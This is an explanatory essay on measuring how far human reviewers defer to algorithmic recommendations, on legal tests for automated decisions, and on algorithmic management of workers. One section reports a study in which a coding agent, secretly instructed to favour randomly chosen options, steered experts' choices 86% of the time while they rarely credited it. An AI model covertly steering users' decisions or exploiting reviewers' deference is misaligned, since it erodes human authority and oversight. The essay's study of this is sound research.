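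Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases and, working alone, would decide 100 of them differently from the system. After seeing the system's recommendations, the reviewer overrides 20 of those 100 and accepts the other 80. The override rate is 2% of all cases, while the deference rate is 80% of the cases the reviewer would have decided differently. A colleague who would have disagreed with the system in only 20 cases, and overrode it in all 20, would have the same override rate but a deference rate of zero.

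| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases the reviewer alone would decide differently | 100 | 20 |
| Recommendations the reviewer overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Deference rate | 80% | 0% |

Ordinary records don't contain the second or fifth row. To calculate the deference rate, an agency has to know what the reviewer would have decided without the recommendation, and nobody observes that in normal work.

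### Finding out what the reviewer would have decided

The simplest way to measure how much reviewers defer to a system is to have them decide a case and record their answer before they see the recommendation. This takes as long as deciding the case without a system, so an agency would probably do it only for a random sample. It may also understate everyday deference, because a reviewer who has already worked out an answer knows the case better and has a position to defend.

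An agency can instead hide the recommendation in a random half of cases. The system still produces one for every case, so the agency can check how often the outcome matches it in each half. If M₀ is the share of outcomes that match when the reviewer cannot see the recommendation, and M₁ the share that match when the reviewer can, then

deference rate = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ (1 − M₀).

For Reviewer A, M₀ is 90% and M₁ is 98%, which gives 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. The formula assumes that seeing a recommendation never causes a reviewer to decide against it. Comparing approval rates alone would not be enough, because if the recommendations turned 40 refusals into approvals and 40 approvals into refusals, the rate would stay the same and the system would seem to have no effect.

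An agency that cannot run an experiment can sometimes compare cases on either side of a score threshold instead. Suppose software recommends approval for applicants who score 600 or more and refusal for the rest. Applicants with 599 and 600 are almost identical, so a large gap in their approval rates must come mostly from the recommendation. If officers approve 85% of those at 600 and 30% of those at 599, changing the recommendation from refusal to approval raises the approval rate by 55 percentage points. This result holds only for borderline cases, and it is invalid if staff can adjust a score to reach the threshold or if something else changes at 600, such as the documents an applicant has to supply.

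The gap between 85% and 30% is a measure of influence, the change in the probability of an outcome when only the recommendation changes:

influence = P(approval, if the system recommends approval) − P(approval, if it recommends refusal).

Suppose Reviewer A defers to the system equally often in every kind of case. If A would approve an applicant without the system, the probability of approval is 100% when the system recommends approval and 20% when it recommends refusal. If A would refuse the applicant, the probability is 80% when the system recommends approval and zero when it recommends refusal. The system's influence is 80 percentage points in both cases, although its recommendations changed only 80 of the 1,000 outcomes.

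The smaller figure, 8%, measures how much difference the system makes while its recommendations mostly match the reviewer's own views. The larger figure, influence, is a better guide to real authority because it measures how far outcomes would follow the system's recommendations if someone rewrote its rules or a new version began to make mistakes.

### Bail judges and Polish clerks

In many American courts, a risk score estimates whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another offence if released before trial, and the judge then decides on bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) analysed the first randomised trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The judge received the score in only some cases. In the preliminary data, providing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

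This result seems to be typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research published mostly between 2010 and 2025 and conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions and are often overridden. The tools are only moderately accurate, so a judge who often disagrees with one is not necessarily making a mistake. In one systematic review, when pretrial tools scored one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not, they gave the first the higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

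A recommendation can still influence decisions beyond the information in the score. From 2011, a Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but not for those with high scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2023) compared cases near the cutoff between moderate and high scores, before and after the change. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in these cases by roughly 40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

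*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises research showing that Kentucky's judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool increased racial disparities and did not raise the total number of releases. In Virginia, judges differed widely in whether they followed the scores at all. The average rate at which judges follow recommendations can therefore hide large differences between groups of defendants or between groups of judges.

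Overrides are also not necessarily a sign of good judgement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges in courts that assign bail cases more or less at random, so differences in results reflect the judges and not the defendants. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking details.

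Unlike American judges, clerks in Polish job centres changed the category that the profiling software proposed in fewer than one case in 100, according to the campaigners and researchers who studied the system before the government abolished it in 2019. Clerks had to justify their decision only when they disagreed with the software, so deference is a likely explanation. But nobody tested how a random group of clerks would decide without seeing the proposed category, so we don't know how often clerks deferred. The override rate may also understate their influence, since a clerk who wanted a different result could have recorded the jobseeker's answers differently and then confirmed what the software proposed.

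### Automation bias and language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. Expertise does not reliably protect people from it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool.

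The Transmitter also describes an experiment, done without computers, in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the agents largely denied being influenced by them, while the students admitted it. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to report reliably whether they defer to a system.

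Experiments with language models show that wrong advice can make people's decisions much less accurate. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT on each. For half of the doctors, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those whose advice was correct. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

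In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose applicants for interview, with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. Without the comparison group, an employer who saw recruiters accept 90% of the recommendations could conclude that the software had learned the recruiters' own preferences.

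### A trial with a secret coin flip

The most informative experiment so far tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes. People in the trial chose the option that their agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported the experiment in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, as evidence that a person's signature may not mean that the person made the decision.

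Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their task was to help a fictional farming cooperative decide whether to extend its advisory programme to all farms or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions they had to make, each with two defensible options.

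| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those in the programme |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the programme | End it |

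For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, to falsify nothing and to change its recommendation if the data clearly favoured the other option. No participant suspected that the researchers had set the agent's preferences.

Because the agent's preferences were random, the trial measures its influence directly. On the first four decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it 50% of the time by chance. The probability of choosing an option was therefore about 86% when the agent favoured it and 14% when it did not, an influence of 72 percentage points. The deference formula gives the same figure: (86 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 72%.

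KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. In 77% of decisions, however, the agent argued for its side before participants had stated a position. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial.

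Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An employer who read these explanations would find sensible professional reasons and little sign of where they came from. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

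The trial has several limitations. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary assistant may not do so consistently. The trial used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the methods but not agriculture, and almost a third had two years of experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. A 72-point effect is too large for these problems to explain entirely, but it could well be smaller among agricultural economists working on their own data.

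Agents without instructions also tend to favor certain options. In a separate check, one such agent chose the same five options in 91% of its runs. A hundred analysts with different habits, each working alone, would make different choices, and readers could see how much the conclusion depended on those choices. If they all followed one model, their results would agree and might look like independent confirmation.

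### Deciding what reaches the reviewer

The agent's side had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation to extend or end the programme, at 17 percentage points, and this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Measuring influence only at the final recommendation would have largely missed this, because participants made up their own minds about a result that the agent's preferences had already shaped.

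Software can have this kind of influence, Boudreaux's "agenda control", without recommending anything, most clearly when it produces a shortlist. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software passes 20 of them to a recruiter, and the recruiter hires one. If the recruiter doesn't hire the candidate the software ranked first, the override rate for its top choice is 100%, but the software has still decided 480 of the 500 applications, or 96%, without anyone reading them.

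To measure this influence, the employer can add a few applicants the software rejected, chosen at random, to the shortlist without marking them. If recruiters want to interview them about as often as the others, the software has been excluding people the recruiters would have considered. If recruiters almost never pick them, the software is probably applying a standard close to the recruiters' own.

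Fraud flags need a similar test, because finding errors in flagged claims seems to confirm that the flags work. Suppose software flags 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims, and investigators find errors in 200 of the flagged claims. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims also contained errors, the software would be no better than random selection at finding errors and would only affect whose errors were found. Investigators should not know which claims came from the random sample, or they may search the flagged ones harder.

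Framing is harder to measure, because the reviewer sees the whole case but only one interpretation of it. According to Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent in the trial influenced people by "making the case for only one option" and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. They suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. A company can test the two-sided version by giving it to some reviewers and the one-sided version to others, then comparing how often each group follows the same recommendation.

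### Planting errors

In a seeded-error test, an organisation plants recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong recommendations among a month's cases and reviewers correct 30. The detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If reviewers also corrected 120 real errors that month, the agency can estimate that there were about 200 in total (120 ÷ 0.6) and that 80 got through. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The agency also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss, before they affect someone's benefit.

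Such tests have precedents in work where mistakes can kill people. The US Transportation Security Administration shows airport security staff images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens as they examine real luggage. American clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents only the testing body knows, and face sanctions if they fail. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for staff who approve the work of AI agents inside AI companies.

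The results probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in normal work, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. Laboratories, for example, usually know which samples are tests, though not the correct results. Planting errors frequently may also improve performance, because rare things are harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

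Covert tests avoid some of these problems. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the result is not directly comparable with scores on projected images. But it does give an agency that relies on announced tests reason to be wary of a high score.

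A seeded-error test requires a recommendation that is clearly wrong. It would have revealed nothing in Anthropic's trial, because both options were defensible. For such decisions, an organisation has to vary the recommendation, as the coin flips did, or hide it from some reviewers. In real cases, hiding it is easier to justify because the person affected gets a full human decision.

### How long an approval takes

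Time per decision is the easiest warning sign to measure, because most case software already records when a reviewer opens a file and when they approve the result. People read about 240 words a minute. If a typical file contains 3,000 words, reading it takes over 12 minutes, so a reviewer who approves it after 90 seconds can't have read all of it. An agency can calculate the share of approvals that took less than the minimum time for a proper check. This share is more useful than an average, because a few long cases can hide hundreds of very short ones.

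The figure also limits what a reviewer can have checked. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of the six anonymous intelligence officers interviewed said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The military said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot verify the officer's account because he was anonymous. If it is right, he had enough time to confirm the person's sex but not to assess the evidence that the person was a militant.

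Participants in Anthropic's trial who worked with the agent took a median of 65 minutes, yet the agent's preferences still determined most of their choices. Time spent also becomes useless as a measure once staff know that managers are watching it, since anyone can leave a file open without reading it. Managers can best use it to decide where to run tests that take more work.

### The legal test

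When someone complains that a computer made a decision that a person signed, courts have to decide which of them made it. The state supreme courts of Indiana, in 2010, and Wisconsin, in 2016, looked at formal authority. They allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges could still decide how much weight to give them, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts. Neither court required evidence of how judges actually used that discretion.

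Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

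The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee sign every result. European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation could still meet the authority and competence requirement on paper with a reviewer who has both but never uses them.

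In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company, gave the lender a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the details of the calculation secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that if scoring did not count as a decision, people would have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the scoring company would not have to explain it.

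This test is roughly about influence, but the evidence before the court was closer to an override rate. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This could be because lenders defer to the score, or because applicants with poor scores usually have debts that would have led to a refusal anyway. A lender could distinguish between these explanations by hiding the score from its loan officers in a random sample of applications, or by comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off.

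Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Under these rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The rules also allow many more fully automated decisions, provided that people receive information about them, can contest them and can obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

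The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital laws. The proposal would let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. A bank could then automate its lending without having to show that using human loan officers was impractical. If such rules lead organisations to drop token reviewers, headcount might fall without any loss of real human authority, and published figures on automated decisions would become more accurate. People would lose something only if organisations also dropped reviewers who had been doing real work.

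### When deferring is right

A high deference rate can be good. If a system is more accurate than the reviewer, a reviewer who overruled it whenever they disagreed would harm the people whose cases they decide. Anthropic's trial offers some support for this. 凤凰网 reports that serious errors in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses people did without AI, but in only 6% of those done with it.

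The example at the start of this section shows why the deference rate is inconclusive. Suppose in the 100 cases where Reviewer A would disagree with the system, the system is right in 80 and the reviewer in 20.

| What the reviewer does in the 100 cases | Deference rate | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 100% | 20 |
| Overrides 20 chosen at random | 80% | 32 on average |
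| Overrides exactly the 20 that are wrong | 80% | 0 |

Random overrides make results worse because, on average, 16 of the 20 would replace a correct result with a wrong one. The reviewer who picks the right 20 has the same override and deference rates but gets every case right. Useful review therefore differs from rubber-stamping in that its overrides are concentrated where the system is wrong. An agency can measure this by having experienced officials decide a sample of overridden and accepted cases again, without knowing which are which. By this standard, the minority of bail judges who improved on the algorithm were reviewing it usefully, and most of the others would have done better to follow it.

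To pick the right cases to override, reviewers need something the system lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for letting a person override an algorithm: errors in the data and unusual facts about the case. It also cites research from 2001 in which simple decision trees with a few cues accurately reproduced British judges' bail decisions. If a reviewer working alone would apply a crude rule of thumb, replacing it with a better rule loses little judgement. The paper also notes that people may prefer a human decision for moral reasons or because they regard it as more legitimate, and greater accuracy does not address that preference.

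Reviewers also have to be able to act on what they notice. Data & Society, a research institute, studied the oversight of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. Its paper *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) concludes that oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing enough of what it does, having meaningful control over it and intervening in time. A loan officer meets these conditions if she knows that a model overestimates the income of self-employed people, sees the tax returns and can stop the payment. An officer who receives only a score and the word "approve" does not meet them, and would be deferring to the model however good it was.

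Reviewers who defer to a good system also tend to lose their means of noticing when it gets worse. If the system's accuracy in disputed cases later falls from 80% to 40%, a reviewer who has stopped reading files will keep accepting its recommendations, and the override rate will not change. An organisation that defers for good reasons should therefore keep checking that those reasons still hold, by comparing recommendations with later outcomes, planting errors, and having someone decide a sample of cases from scratch each month.

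A system's accuracy justifies deferring to it only on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Whether a cooperative should judge its farms by yield per hectare or by yield relative to costs depends on what its members want from the programme. When an analyst lets an agent settle that question, no gain in accuracy can make up for the fact that neither the members nor the analyst made the choice.

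## Software that directs and assesses workers

Employers also use software to make decisions about their own staff, such as who works on Saturday, which order a courier delivers next and whose performance calls for a warning. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or discipline workers. It may take away workers' freedom to organise their own day and supervisors' authority to organise it for them.

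*Algorithms at Work*, a research review by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), starts from the fact that managers have long controlled work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining the people who do it. Software can direct workers by recommending an action or restricting what they see, as when a warehouse scanner shows only the next item to collect. Allocating tasks, setting the pace and drawing up rosters are all forms of direction. Software can evaluate workers by recording what they do and turning customers' scores into a rating. It can discipline them by giving high scorers better shifts and replacing low scorers. Supervisors did all of this before computers, but software can do it continuously and for everyone at once, and workers often can't find out the rules it follows.

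### A delivery rider's shift

Food-delivery apps combine most of these functions, and a lawsuit in Bologna made part of one system public. Until late 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts on Mondays. The software kept statistics on how reliably riders turned up and how often they worked at busy weekend times. Riders with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., but the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer good shifts were left. A rider who fell ill on a busy Friday could therefore score worse on both statistics and find less work the following week. In 2020 the court ruled that the system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, even if they were sick or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

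The table follows a shift on a typical app of this kind.

| Stage | Data that go in | What the software decides | What people at the company can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Past attendance, hours worked at busy times | Who chooses shifts first | The statistics and the number of shifts |
| Offer of an order | Phone location, distance, when the food will be ready | Which rider gets the order | The matching rules, or a single order if something goes wrong |
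| Delivery | Location, time spent at each stop | Suggested route and expected time | The expected times |
| After the shift | Customer ratings, missed shifts, signs of fraud | New statistics, warnings, suspension | The thresholds, or a suspension if someone reviews it |

Most of the powers in the last column belong to head office. The support worker who answers a rider's call can usually reassign an order, but not change the booking rules. Deliveroo made exceptions for accidents during a shift and for technical faults, so it could have made one for illness or strikes. People at the company chose the rule, and they held the authority a local shift manager would once have had.

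Suspension is the most serious decision in the table. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated suspensions of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that no human reviewed these decisions and that Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* includes Article 22, the EU rule on solely automated decisions, in the legal basis for the fine.

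Software that manages workers can make many mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third of whom said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, but a platform could use its own records to calculate what share of deactivated workers were later cleared.

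Many riders and drivers who work through platforms are self-employed, so a platform's headcount leaves them out. In an ordinary firm, workers and their managers can both stay on the payroll after software takes over their decisions. Suppose a parcel depot employs 90 drivers and six dispatchers. The dispatchers decide who drives which route, and the drivers decide the order of their stops. The depot then buys software that makes both decisions. The drivers now follow a list on their phones, and the dispatchers answer calls about missing parcels and find cover for drivers who are ill. The depot still employs 96 people with the same job titles.

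If dispatchers had always set the order of stops, drivers would lose no discretion when software took over all the dispatchers' decisions. A survey of the drivers' discretion would therefore show no change. Measuring algorithmic management requires surveying both workers and managers.

### How common is algorithmic management?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 70,316 workers in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025, calling randomly selected mobile numbers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The survey asked about eight tasks that managers typically do and that "automatic" systems sometimes do with little or no human input. The main results exclude the self-employed.

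About 24% said a digital device automatically allocated their shifts, and 21% said the same of their tasks. Automatic rewards affected 13%, rankings against colleagues 12% and automated instructions 10%. Another 7% said the system could cancel their shifts if their rating fell too low, 5% said a device set their pace of work, and 4% said it used online customer ratings to allocate their work. National figures vary widely. In Poland, 40% had their tasks allocated automatically, compared with 7% in Greece.

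The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a 2025 study that surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firm used ten or more.

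Four countries took part in both surveys.

| Country | Firms using any of the 15 tools | Workers with automatic shifts | Workers with automatic tasks | Workers whose pace a device sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 81% | 27% | 13% | 6% |
| Germany | 78% | 23% | 22% | 4% |
| Italy | 76% | 20% | 15% | 1% |
| Spain | 78% | 32% | 30% | 7% |

The results are compatible because the surveys count different things. A firm that automatically schedules 50 of its 1,000 employees counts in full in the first column, but only 5% of its staff would report having their shifts set automatically. The OECD's definition also includes software that only collects data, such as a digital record of working hours. The workers' answers are therefore the better starting point for measuring who makes decisions.

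Workers' reports of automatic allocation can be wrong. A nurse who receives a roster on her phone may not know whether a program or the ward manager wrote it. She might report automatic allocation when the manager wrote the roster, or fail to report it when a program wrote the roster and the manager read it out at a meeting.

Algorithmic management has spread well beyond platforms, but unevenly. Workers who used only mobile devices reported an average of 1.6 of the eight practices, compared with about 0.95 for all workers. Firms are also more willing to use software to instruct workers than to evaluate them. In the four European countries, 69% of firms used tools for instruction and 35% used tools for evaluation. Across all six countries, 14% used tools that penalize poor performance.

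### What managers say about their own autonomy

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used the tools said the tools improved the quality of their decisions. The OECD attributes this to more information, faster decisions and greater autonomy in making them. On the face of it, this is evidence that managers do not lose authority to the software.

It may well be true of many of them, but managers can gain freedom from their superiors while following the software more closely. Bloom and colleagues' questions to plant managers also left this possibility open. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers reported that they or others could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A manager who cannot follow the logic of a recommendation will find it hard to know when to reject it. The survey covered only current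 managers, so it missed any whose posts had disappeared.

It would be more informative to ask how many of the last 20 rosters the manager changed before publishing them. As with any low override rate, a low number could mean either that the manager agreed with the software or that the manager deferred to it.

### Discretion and employment in Britain

The longest series on workers' discretion comes from Britain's Skills and Employment Survey. In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues analyse the 2024 round, the eighth since 1986. Interviewers questioned 2,824 working adults at home in England, Wales and Scotland, 32% of those randomly selected. Each round has a new sample, and the researchers compare employees aged 20 to 60 across rounds.

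Respondents rate how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. Their answers range from "a great deal" (4 points) to none or almost none (1 point). The researchers average the four answers and round the result, and a score of 4 counts as high discretion. Someone who answers "a great deal" three times and "a fair amount" once qualifies, because the average of 3.75 rounds to 4, while someone who answers "a fair amount" every time scores only 3. The share with high discretion can therefore fall a long way while most people still have some influence.

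Another question is about how much say employees have in decisions that affect how they do their job. The table shows both measures beside the official employment rate for people aged 16 to 64, rounded to about the nearest percentage point.

| Year | High discretion over own tasks | A great deal or quite a lot of say in wider decisions | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 62% | – | About 69% |
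| 2001 | Similar to 2012 | 37% | About 73% |
| 2012 | 44% | – | About 71% |
| 2024 | 34% | 28% | About 75% |

Between 1992 and 2024, the employment rate rose by about six percentage points, while the share of employees with high discretion fell by 28 percentage points. Using employment to measure workers' influence would therefore have wrongly suggested that their influence had grown.

The same survey also asks about job cuts. In 2024, 29% of workers reported reductions in their line of work over the previous five years, the lowest share since the question was first asked in 2001. In 2017, workers whose organisations had introduced new technology were nearly 20% more likely to report cuts. *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, reports that this link had virtually disappeared by 2024. Technology had become a poor predictor of job losses, but workers' discretion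 was still falling.

Formal consultation did not give employees much influence over decisions, so the number of meetings is as misleading a guide to that influence as the number of staff. In 2024, 74% of employees said their employer held meetings where they could express their views, more than in any earlier round of the survey, but only 28% thought they could influence decisions affecting their work.

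None of these questions is about outcomes for other people. A benefits officer might choose the order of the day's cases, work at a comfortable pace and report high discretion, even if a computer had already decided every claim. The survey measures workers' control over their own work, which is only one part of decision authority.

### Did software cause the fall?

Most of the 28-point fall came too early for algorithmic management to explain it. Eighteen points had gone by 2012, the year Uber started in London, and the steepest drop was between 1992 and 2001. Employers had other ways to restrict discretion in the 1990s, including targets, audits and detailed procedures. From 1998, for example, a government strategy divided a daily literacy hour in English primary schools into timed parts, beginning with 15 minutes of reading or writing with the whole class. Teachers who followed it had less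 say over the lesson, even though it did not rely on software.

The ten points lost since 2012 are harder to explain. The decline between 2017 and 2024 was especially large among care workers, sales staff and associate professionals, a group that includes technicians. In the EU survey, automated direction was relatively common in health and automated evaluation in retail, so software could have contributed to the decline in similar British jobs. But staff shortages, cost-cutting and new procedures during the pandemic could have had the same effect in those jobs.

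If Britain had the EU's rate of automatic task allocation, 21%, and 44% of those workers would otherwise have had high discretion, the software could lower the national share of workers with high discretion by only about nine percentage points (0.21 × 44). This rough estimate assumes that all of them lost it because of the software, which is very unlikely. Other practices, such as ranking, could affect more people.

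The EU survey also found only a very weak association between algorithmic management and autonomy. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked workers how much control they had over the order, method and speed of their work. The correlation between this control and the number of algorithmic practices was −0.05, so differences in algorithmic management account for about 0.25% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in autonomy. The researchers have not yet adjusted for sector or country. If employers mainly introduce the software in jobs that already have little autonomy, the correlation could overstate the software's effect.

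Averages can hide a larger effect on a few people. About 2% of EU workers were subject to every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management that the researchers identified, and they clearly had less autonomy and more stress. The same was true of the roughly 7%, many of them in transport and mining, whose employers tracked them physically and directed them automatically. Algorithmic management has probably reduced discretion in some jobs, but it probably explains only a small part of the long decline in discretion in Britain.

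To separate a machine's orders from a manager's, the British survey could add a few questions to its existing four:

- Who or what usually decides which task you do next: you, a colleague, a manager, a written procedure or a computer program?
- If it is a program, can your manager change its instruction, and when did that last happen?
- Before your employer introduced the program, who made this decision?

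The third question distinguishes workers who have lost a choice from workers who already followed instructions and now get them from a different source. The answers would still not show which changes the software caused, because an employer might introduce it and tighten targets in the same month.

To estimate how such software affects workers' discretion, researchers could compare similar workplaces before and after some of them adopt it. Suppose the share of staff with high discretion falls from 44% to 34% in depots that introduce route-planning software and from 44% to 40% in depots that do not. The software would account for about six of the ten percentage points lost in the first group, provided both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

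### When software gives workers more choice

Software can also widen workers' choices, most clearly over when they work. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen, 2019) uses hourly records of Uber drivers to estimate how much they valued being able to change their hours at short notice. It finds that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would have from less flexible ones. A taxi company that assigned fixed shifts would have given them less control over their time, even if a human had drawn up the roster.

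Uber's drivers chose their hours, but its software set fares and could suspend their accounts. Drivers can have a formal right to refuse rides and still feel unable to use it. Simet and Bacciarelli cite interviews in which platform drivers said they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings.

The effects also depend on how an employer introduces the software. A Norwegian survey cited by FEPS, a European think tank, linked algorithmic management to lower autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. Workers reported fewer of these problems where they had influence over decisions. This could mean that participation protects workers, or that considerate employers both consult their staff and choose less intrusive software.

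Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested consultation in a laboratory experiment. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on designs they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs. However, the participants judged the designs and did not work under them for months.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) sets rules for algorithmic management by companies that organise work through an app or website. These companies must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker's account, end the contract or do something equally harmful. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the company must reply in writing within two weeks.

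Platforms also have to oversee the effects of automated decisions and evaluate them at least every two years. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that they must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to do this, including the right to override the system. The directive protects these people from dismissal for using that right. These requirements go further than a rule that only requires a signature, because they cover the reviewers' time, knowledge and independence as well as their formal powers.

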